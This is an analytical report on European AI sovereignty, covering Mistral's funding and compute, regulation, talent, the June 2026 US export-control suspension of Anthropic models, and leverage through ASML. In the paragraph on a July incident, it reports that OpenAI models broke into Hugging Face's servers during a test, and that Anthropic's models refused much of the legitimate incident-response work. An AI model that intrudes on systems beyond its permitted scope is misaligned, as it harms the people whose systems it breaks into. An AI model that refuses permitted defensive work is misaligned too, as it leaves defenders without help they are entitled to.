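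All four companies in the study are American, so it measures Europe's access to American models rather than its ability to train its own. The study still gives the founders some indirect support. If privacy law held up Google and Meta despite their large legal teams, it may well slow a small European lab that wants to train on similar data. The size of this effect is unknown, but the AI Office's expert forum considered computing power and energy more urgent than clearer rules on data.

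### The Brussels effect

Supporters of the AI Act hope for a "Brussels effect", which could outweigh these costs. This is the tendency of multinational companies to follow EU rules worldwide, because they want to sell in the EU and find one product cheaper to maintain than several. AI seems a good candidate for it, since a separate model for Europe would be expensive to build and maintain.

The best test so far is the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, and developers that sign can use it to show they comply with the Act. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed in full. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as the European labs Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

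Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", Euronews (2025) reported. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

All three leading American labs signed, which is a success for the EU. But they had good reasons of their own to sign, since the Act binds them either way and Bertuzzi reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature also doesn't prove that a company behaves the same way outside Europe.

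*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares several US state bills with the EU's AI Act and with companies' voluntary safety policies. It describes a rough consensus, though definitions and scope are still disputed, and attributes the consensus to governments and companies influencing one another. The EU can therefore claim some credit for this consensus, but it is hard to say how much.

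GovAI's cases are evidence against the effect. Meta split the market by withholding a model from Europe, whereas under the theory a company changes its product for everyone. Negele and colleagues expect more such splits if companies come to see European rules as unstable. Csernatoni (2025), in *The EU's AI Power Play*, warns that the EU could also lose its credibility as a setter of norms by shifting to deregulation.

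EU rules can influence what companies sell in Europe, but they can't make anyone sell there. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU could use its market of 440 million consumers to bargain for guaranteed access to frontier models, since American labs will need foreign revenue to pay for ever larger training runs. That might work with a company, but less well with a government that treats AI as a security matter. In 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Washington lifted the controls within weeks, but *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) draws the lesson that people outside Europe can grant and withdraw access. GovAI concludes that US security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

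### Where the researchers go

Europe employs more top AI researchers than one would expect from its place in the model rankings. Negele and colleagues cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo, which identifies top researchers by their papers at the most selective conferences. In 2022 most of them worked in the US, 12% in China, 8% in continental Europe and 8% in the UK. By this count Europe had more than China, whose labs are now well ahead of Europe's. The figures are four years old, and a conference paper is an uncertain sign that someone can train a large model, but Europe doesn't seem to be behind simply because it lacks top researchers.

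The EU lacks engineers for the most advanced AI work, with fewer than 63 qualified candidates for every 100 vacancies. It has more than enough people for ordinary software and data jobs that use basic AI methods. Several EU countries have more AI experts per head than the US or China, but these experts are spread over many small centres. Amsterdam, Berlin and Paris are the only EU cities among the world's 25 largest AI hubs, while London, outside the EU, ranks eighth.

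Many of the strongest researchers leave for the US, though Negele and colleagues don't say how many. Money is part of the reason, and it also pays for the computing power and leading AI systems that attract them. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* notes that talent gathers where capital and computing power are abundant. According to a commentary from VUB, a university in Brussels, the best AI systems also attract the best people, who then improve them further. Other researchers stay in Europe but work for American-owned companies, such as DeepMind in London. Europe can also benefit from these companies, as Mistral's founders came from the Paris offices of DeepMind and Meta.

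It is hard to find evidence that any public scheme has brought large numbers of frontier researchers back to Europe. The EU has set up RAISE, a programme to support AI in science. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a "Frontier AI Initiative" to attract and keep people able to build the most advanced models, but they gave no details at the time. Mistral AI's policy demands include bringing Europeans back.

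The wider market may be helping more than the schemes. Some EU countries now gain more AI workers than they lose. Many come from India, where 28% of Ireland's AI workforce and 13% of Germany's took their first degree. American politics could help too. In a 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, 75% of the American scientists who responded said they were considering a move abroad. Many of them may not move, though, and the unhappiest scientists were probably the most likely to respond.

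### Is know-how the real bottleneck?

Stasenko and Langlais (2026), who help run the small French lab Pleias, argue in *EU AI* that Europe's main shortage is of practical skill in training models. They say no amount of computing power will make up for it.

Their argument rests on a change in how labs work. In 2023 a lab could treat a model as a single project in which it collected text, trained the model and released it. Today each generation of models helps make the next. Existing models select the training data, create the simulated environments in which new models practise, and grade their answers. These models may not be the ones the lab sells. A team that stops training loses its tools and its sense of what works, and a newcomer can't buy either the way it buys chips. By this account the US and China each have about ten labs that keep training models this way, while Europe has at most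 one.

Langlais had made the point more bluntly about the EU's 2025 action plan, describing a feeling of being "surrounded by generals and regulators with no soldiers" (quoted in Briefly's *AI Continent*).

The shortage of advanced engineers fits this explanation, and so does China's lead over Europe despite having fewer top researchers in 2022. The mechanism is plausible, though Pleias has an interest in the conclusion because it would gain from public money for small labs. The explanation is less convincing as an alternative to the shortage of compute. People learn to run very large training jobs by running them, and Negele and colleagues point out that producing synthetic data, which models now generate to train other models, also takes a lot of computing power. Stasenko and Langlais themselves say that Europe has built real expertise in large-scale training only on its public supercomputers.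 They wrote in June 2026, before Mistral Large 4 showed that at least one European team can still improve quickly.

If they are right, the EU should worry less about how many chips its gigafactories have and more about whether the same teams can use them year after year. Short grants of computing time to many projects would do little to build that skill.

### A CERN for AI

Several groups want Europe to pool its efforts in one laboratory. The model is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European states fund jointly. The proposals differ a good deal:

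- The Centre for Future Generations wants a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models. It would also do safety research and work with countries such as the UK, Canada and Japan. The think tank lists this among its long-term options, behind more urgent ones such as joining up capital markets.
- The The54 signatories want well-funded AI research institutions, in the plural, on the pattern of the existing ELLIS Institutes and with close ties to European companies.
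- Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, favours a coalition of liberal democracies, because Europe has the economic weight but neither a frontier lab nor the compute to train one.
- Helmholtz, the German research organisation, makes a scientific case for open European frontier models. Outside researchers can't properly study how such models come about unless someone opens up the whole training process.

A site with 100,000 chips would cost about €4.3 billion to build at gigafactory prices. OpenAI expected to have well over a million chips by the end of 2025. Even one million would take ten such sites, or about €43 billion, not counting electricity and salaries.

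Pooling would at least reduce duplication. Piotr Sankowski, a Warsaw computer scientist who helped start The54, blames national silos and overlapping research networks for holding Europe back, and according to Kostanic's headline, none of the 35 national language models is competitive. A joint lab need not be in one place. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele examine distributed training, which splits the work between several sites, as a way around Europe's small power connections and its governments' difficulty agreeing on a location.

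The VUB commentary calls a European model at the top level "simply impossible", on the grounds that those who have the best models will improve fastest, chips are scarce, and even Meta, Microsoft and xAI struggle to keep up. This seems too strong, because the same reasoning would have ruled out the Chinese labs, which are only months behind. It is a better argument against expecting a new institution to catch up from scratch.

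Staffing could be harder than funding. An AI lab would have to compete with OpenAI and Google for researchers, probably on public pay scales, whereas CERN has no rich corporate rivals with bigger particle accelerators. The lab would also need to train models continuously, so it could not stop each time a grant ran out.

Politics could also delay EU spending on this scale, because it involves budget powers that require all 27 governments to agree. A single government can hold up the rest, as Hungary did with an €18 billion aid package for Ukraine. The54's signatories see the current negotiations over the EU's 2028–2034 budget as the real deadline, and warn that anything left out "will not exist before 2035".

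## Can a European company reach the frontier, and does Europe need one?

A European company can probably stay within about a year of the best American models, but catching up would take far more computing power than Mistral has or expects to have soon. Most everyday uses of AI don't require the best model. Europe still has good reason to want a capable model that no foreign government can withdraw, and downloaded Chinese models already partly meet that need.

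### What Mistral has to work with

Mistral, at least, can now raise growth-stage capital. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes this as the largest equity round any European technology company had completed. The South Korean electronics company Samsung led the round, and one of the co-leads was the roughly €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that Europe's largest technology companies wouldn't have to raise money abroad. A year earlier, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML had led a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*).

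Mistral's revenue is growing fast from a low base. Arthur Mensch, its co-founder and chief executive, put it at more than $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million twelve months earlier, and was aiming for $1 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. These are annualised figures, which project a recent month's sales over a full year. In the same month, Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $14 billion, about 35 times as much, and raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

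The difference in computing power is larger still. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. OpenAI's expected total is over a million chips, though the comparison is slightly unfair because that figure includes the chips that serve its users. But a lab with more chips can also run many more experiments before it commits to a final training run.

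Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Six times the Large 4 cluster would be about 23,000 chips. At the EU gigafactories' expected cost of €43,000 per chip, the extra 19,000 would cost about €800 million, which Mistral can afford. A million chips would cost €43 billion at that price, equal to 14 funding rounds the size of September's.

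Mistral, Nvidia, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX plan a larger site near Paris that should reach 1.4 gigawatts in 2030, according to *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance*. Large 4's cluster draws 10 megawatts. At the same power per chip, the new campus could hold more than 500,000 similar chips. Mistral might get only some of those chips, and the American labs will have expanded too by then.

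Money doesn't explain why Mistral trails the Chinese labs. Z.ai raised about $560 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, roughly a sixth of what Mistral raised in September. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had a reputation as the best open model in the world before Mistral released Large 4 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

Mistral is also losing customers to Chinese competitors. In October 2026 the German search engine Ecosia replaced Mistral's models with Qwen, GLM and Kimi, which it runs on European servers, and halved its costs, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026). Mistral ought to be able to keep a European customer that cares about where its data goes, but open Chinese models on European servers met that need for less money.

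Price may remain a problem with the new model. Artificial Analysis found that the preview of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral says the full release uses 47% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task than GLM-5.3, which would help if its price per token is not much higher than GLM-5.3's.

Mistral now offers its customers a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. EU Alternative's *The State of European AI* (August 2026) raised the possibility that Mistral, Europe's last contender, had stopped trying to win and was becoming a host for Chinese models. Mistral released Large 4 two months later, so it hasn't given up training its own. Hosting a rival's model is a sensible way to keep customers who would otherwise leave, but by doing so Mistral also admits that some of them prefer the rival.

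### Aleph Alpha's exit and Domyn's attempt

Mistral once had European competitors. Aleph Alpha, a German lab, secured a €500 million package from a group of German companies that included SAP, Bosch and the retailer Schwarz. About a year later it quietly stopped trying to build frontier models, and it now sells software that helps businesses and public bodies use AI under their own control. Well-funded British start-ups had also faltered or stopped making major models by January 2025, when Fortune (2025) described Mistral as increasingly alone.

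Aleph Alpha shows the risk of funding a frontier lab only partway. Its €500 million was a very large sum for a European start-up, but a lab has to spend such sums again on each new generation of models. Selling software that works with any company's model is a safer business.

The EU is now backing another attempt. In June 2026 the Commission selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters (weights) that covers all 24 official EU languages. That minimum is less than half the size of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters and covers the same languages. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the consortium will need some other advantage. The project could provide a fully public alternative or train more engineers, but it doesn't look like a plan to reach the frontier.

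### Could Europe catch up cheaply, as DeepSeek did?

Optimists often point to DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Chinese lab released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1, and reports spread that it had cost less than $6 million. The figure is real, but it covers very little. It comes from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model underneath R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.6 million

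This figure is what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. DeepSeek states in the same report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

DeepSeek had a long head start on all of these. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with US export controls on China. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had already built a cluster of about 10,000 older Nvidia chips in 2021, before the controls began. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 newer chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. The V3 report names about 200 contributors. The final run was cheap, but it relied on an experienced team with a lot of equipment.

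Mistral has now tried something similar with Large 4. A Grace Blackwell chip can do roughly two and a half times as many operations a second as an H800, so the cluster that trained Large 4 had more than four times the raw computing power of the one that trained V3. Large 4 rivals the best Chinese models in coding but trails them overall.

DeepSeek's cheap catch-up looks more repeatable now that Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have also come within months of the American labs, though none has overtaken them. Following costs less than leading, partly because followers can see what works in the leader's products and can even use those products to train their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. A European company that did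 this would find it harder to escape a lawsuit.

A European lab could plausibly match the best Chinese labs for a few billion euros, but no lab has yet matched the best American ones on that budget.

### The case for using other people's models

Von der Leyen moved towards the sceptics in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, when she said Europe doesn't have to develop frontier technology to "draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026) point out in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions* that the message a year earlier was that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". The new plan is to use AI where Europe already has valuable data. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists health, transport, food and farming, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space.

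Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal-AI company Legora, goes further and considers a competitive European frontier lab wishful thinking. He sees models as a raw material and the products that companies build on them as the real opportunity. Legora's success supports this, since it runs entirely on models it buys from others and was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion. Yet when Politico asked whether getting new models later than American rivals was a disadvantage, he said that of course it was.

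The adoption figures are probably the best argument for this side. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Huxiu gives the breakdown:

| Businesses | Share using AI in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% |
| Romania | 5.2% |
| Large companies, EU | 55% |
| Small and medium-sized companies, EU | About 19% |

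Danish and Romanian companies can buy largely the same models, but the Danish ones are eight times as likely to use AI. Something other than where the best model is made must be holding Romania back, such as skills, industry mix or company size. A European frontier model would do little to change any of these.

Europe is also earning money from the AI boom without leading in models. In The Straits Times' *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), the columnist Soumaya Keynes compares the idea that the EU could catch up by spending about €800 billion over three years on a frontier model to a casual jogger's dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. She also argues that the boom is already visible in European data. Dutch machinery output was 43% higher in September 2026 than a year before, helped by ASML. That growth reflects sales of equipment to chipmakers rather than factories becoming more productive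 by using AI, so it is better evidence for specialising in part of the supply chain than for the gains von der Leyen promised.

### The case for building

Mensch replied to the sceptics on 15 October 2026 with an essay, "Build or surrender". He thinks Europe is about to repeat its mistake with the internet, when it built applications on other people's platforms. Its companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He argues that AI would be worse because the internet runs on open standards that nobody owns, while the owner of a closed model can raise its price, restrict its uses or withdraw it. In May he had told a French parliamentary inquiry that Europe had two years to act, according to the French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*.

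Mensch considers open models only a partial answer to this. Users can keep the version they have, but they don't decide what is released next, when, or under which licence. KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) quotes him as writing that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." The licences of some recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already carry conditions.

The trade-balance argument for European models is weaker than the argument about control. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, argues that software companies now spend part of what they used to pay engineers on AI models, and that without European models this money goes to the US. This is a real concern, but importing something useful doesn't by itself make a country poorer. Running an open Chinese model on a French server also keeps much of the spending in Europe,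 apart from the cost of the chips.

A frontier lab also has wider benefits. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, wrote in response to Mensch that such labs teach young researchers the fundamentals and produce founders of new companies. He added that robots need the same infrastructure and insights as language models, so giving up on one means giving up on the other. That would be a problem for Europe, which hopes to specialise in industrial AI. Nicole Lemke of interface, a European think tank, takes a middle view. She argues that Europe need not win the race but needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its lead in applied AI.

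Both camps have money at stake. Mensch wants to raise more capital for Mistral, and Legora's business depends on buying other companies' models. KIberblick also points out that a company in Cologne that uses a model from Paris still relies on another company's model. The model comes under more favorable law, but the company needs a way out of that contract too.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a good model is enough or Europe needs one of the best. Cheap open models are usually good enough to translate a letter or summarise a contract. A good model is much less likely to be enough in cyber defence, where the attacker may have a better one, or in research, where a rival may make the discovery first. Europe could reasonably buy models for routine work and still want its own for cyber defence and research.

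### Europe 2031 and a reply

*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that researchers with links to MIT, Google DeepMind and Oxford published on 11 June 2026, illustrates the fear of exclusion. It follows a European civil servant who can't persuade her superiors to invest in AI quickly enough. By 2031 Europe is economically irrelevant and the EU is close to breaking up. The scenario's remedy, which differs from Mensch's, is for Europe to become the best place to build data centres, with special zones and lighter rules, and to obtain guaranteed access to frontier models.

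In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology and geopolitics, argues that Europe should compete at putting AI to good use, because last year's model is good enough for most work. Caudron compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, where buses and cargo bikes would move people and goods better. Caudron also argues that the scenario's remedy, data centres full of American chips and models, would make Europe more dependent on the US, and that American law would still apply to the American companies that run the data centres.

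The objection to the remedy is persuasive. Caudron is less convincing when he argues that no superpower can risk using AI as a weapon because that would bring down the world order. The US government restricted access to two leading models the day after *Europe 2031* appeared, and this did not bring down the world order.

Competition economist Cristina Caffarra criticizes the scenario on different grounds. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she objects more to the idea that Europe should pay almost any price for frontier models than to the claim that it needs them. She is equally critical of Anton Leicht's newer proposal that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she warns that this would leave European industry even more captive to the American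 labs.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models, for 18 days because of a US export-control directive. Huxiu reported that European banks, hospitals and government departments lost the models without warning. Anthropic could not have kept the service running, whatever its goodwill or commercial interest.

How much this hurt depended on what else a customer could use. These were three of the candidates at the time, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

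| Substitute | Score | Lag behind the US at release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, closed) | 161.7 | None | Washington could restrict it too |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, open) | 151.0 | 5 months | A Chinese company controls future versions |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (open) | 142.5 | 16 months | Much less capable |

Most customers could have switched to another American model and lost little. GPT-5.5 Pro was less than two months old and was still only a few points below the top score in early September. Customers could also have used Anthropic's older models, since the directive seems to have covered only the newest two.

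An order covering every American lab would have been much more serious. A company already running Kimi K2.6 in Europe could have kept using it, but would have fallen back to roughly the American standard of November 2025, which is enough for most office work. Relying on Mistral Medium 3.5 instead would have meant falling back to the standard of the end of 2024. The European option would have been much better if Mistral Large 4 had existed.

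An incident in July gives some evidence that Chinese open models can substitute for American ones in an emergency. During a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's team first tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused much of the work for safety reasons, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

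Relying on Chinese models carries its own risks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, warns that China might restrict exports of future versions and that a developer could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Stock has an interest in saying so, because Mistral sells competing models. Running a model on isolated machines reduces the risk of leaks but not the risk of export restrictions.

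Switching also takes preparation. KIberblick advises companies to choose a replacement in advance, write software that can work with several models and keep tests that don't depend on one supplier. In an 18-day interruption, these steps would have protected a European hospital better than a frontier lab that was still under construction.

For a longer dispute, the best case for Mistral may be Huxiu's comparison with Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Critics called Galileo a waste because the American GPS was free. Galileo came late and over budget, and it failed for several days in 2019, but Europe no longer has to accept American terms for navigation. A model that's good enough to use can give similar bargaining power, even if it isn't the best in the world.

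### EuroStack and ASML

A European model still needs chips, data centres and software, most of which come from American companies. EuroStack is a proposal for European control of the whole supply chain, and Caffarra is one of its leading advocates. A 2025 study for Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, put the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. That averages about €30 billion a year, as much as the entire gigafactory programme, but the ten-year total is only slightly more than Mensch's estimate of what European companies pay American cloud and software firms in a single year.

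EuroStack could secure some parts of the chain more easily than others. European cloud providers already host open models, and governments could strengthen them by buying from them. That would guarantee somewhere to run a substitute if the events of June were repeated, but Europe would still need the substitute itself. Advanced chips would be far harder to secure. The EU wants 20% of world chip production by 2030, but its auditors warned in 2025 that it was heading for less than 12%, and much of that will be unsuitable for AI. *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (Puel, 2026) proposes sovereignty in selected technologies, which seems more realistic than trying to control all of them.

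Europe could instead bargain with the technology that others need from it. ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make Nvidia's AI processors, so American labs depend on ASML indirectly. In theory, Europe could make the continued supply of these machines conditional on guaranteed access to frontier models. The Centre for Future Generations recommends strengthening this kind of leverage, starting with a thorough map of who depends on whom.

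The threat would be difficult to carry out. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own, so stopping new sales would take a long time to hurt the American labs. Withholding maintenance would work faster, but it would hurt TSMC and Samsung first, and Samsung is Mistral's lead investor. ASML would also lose part of its sales, which were €32.7 billion in 2025. Washington could retaliate, because ASML makes a crucial part of the machines' light source in California. And the Dutch government, which issues the export licences, would have to agree to risk the country's most valuable company for the rest of the EU. The leverage is probably most useful in negotiations over access before a crisis, because Europe's own gigafactories will need the same chips.
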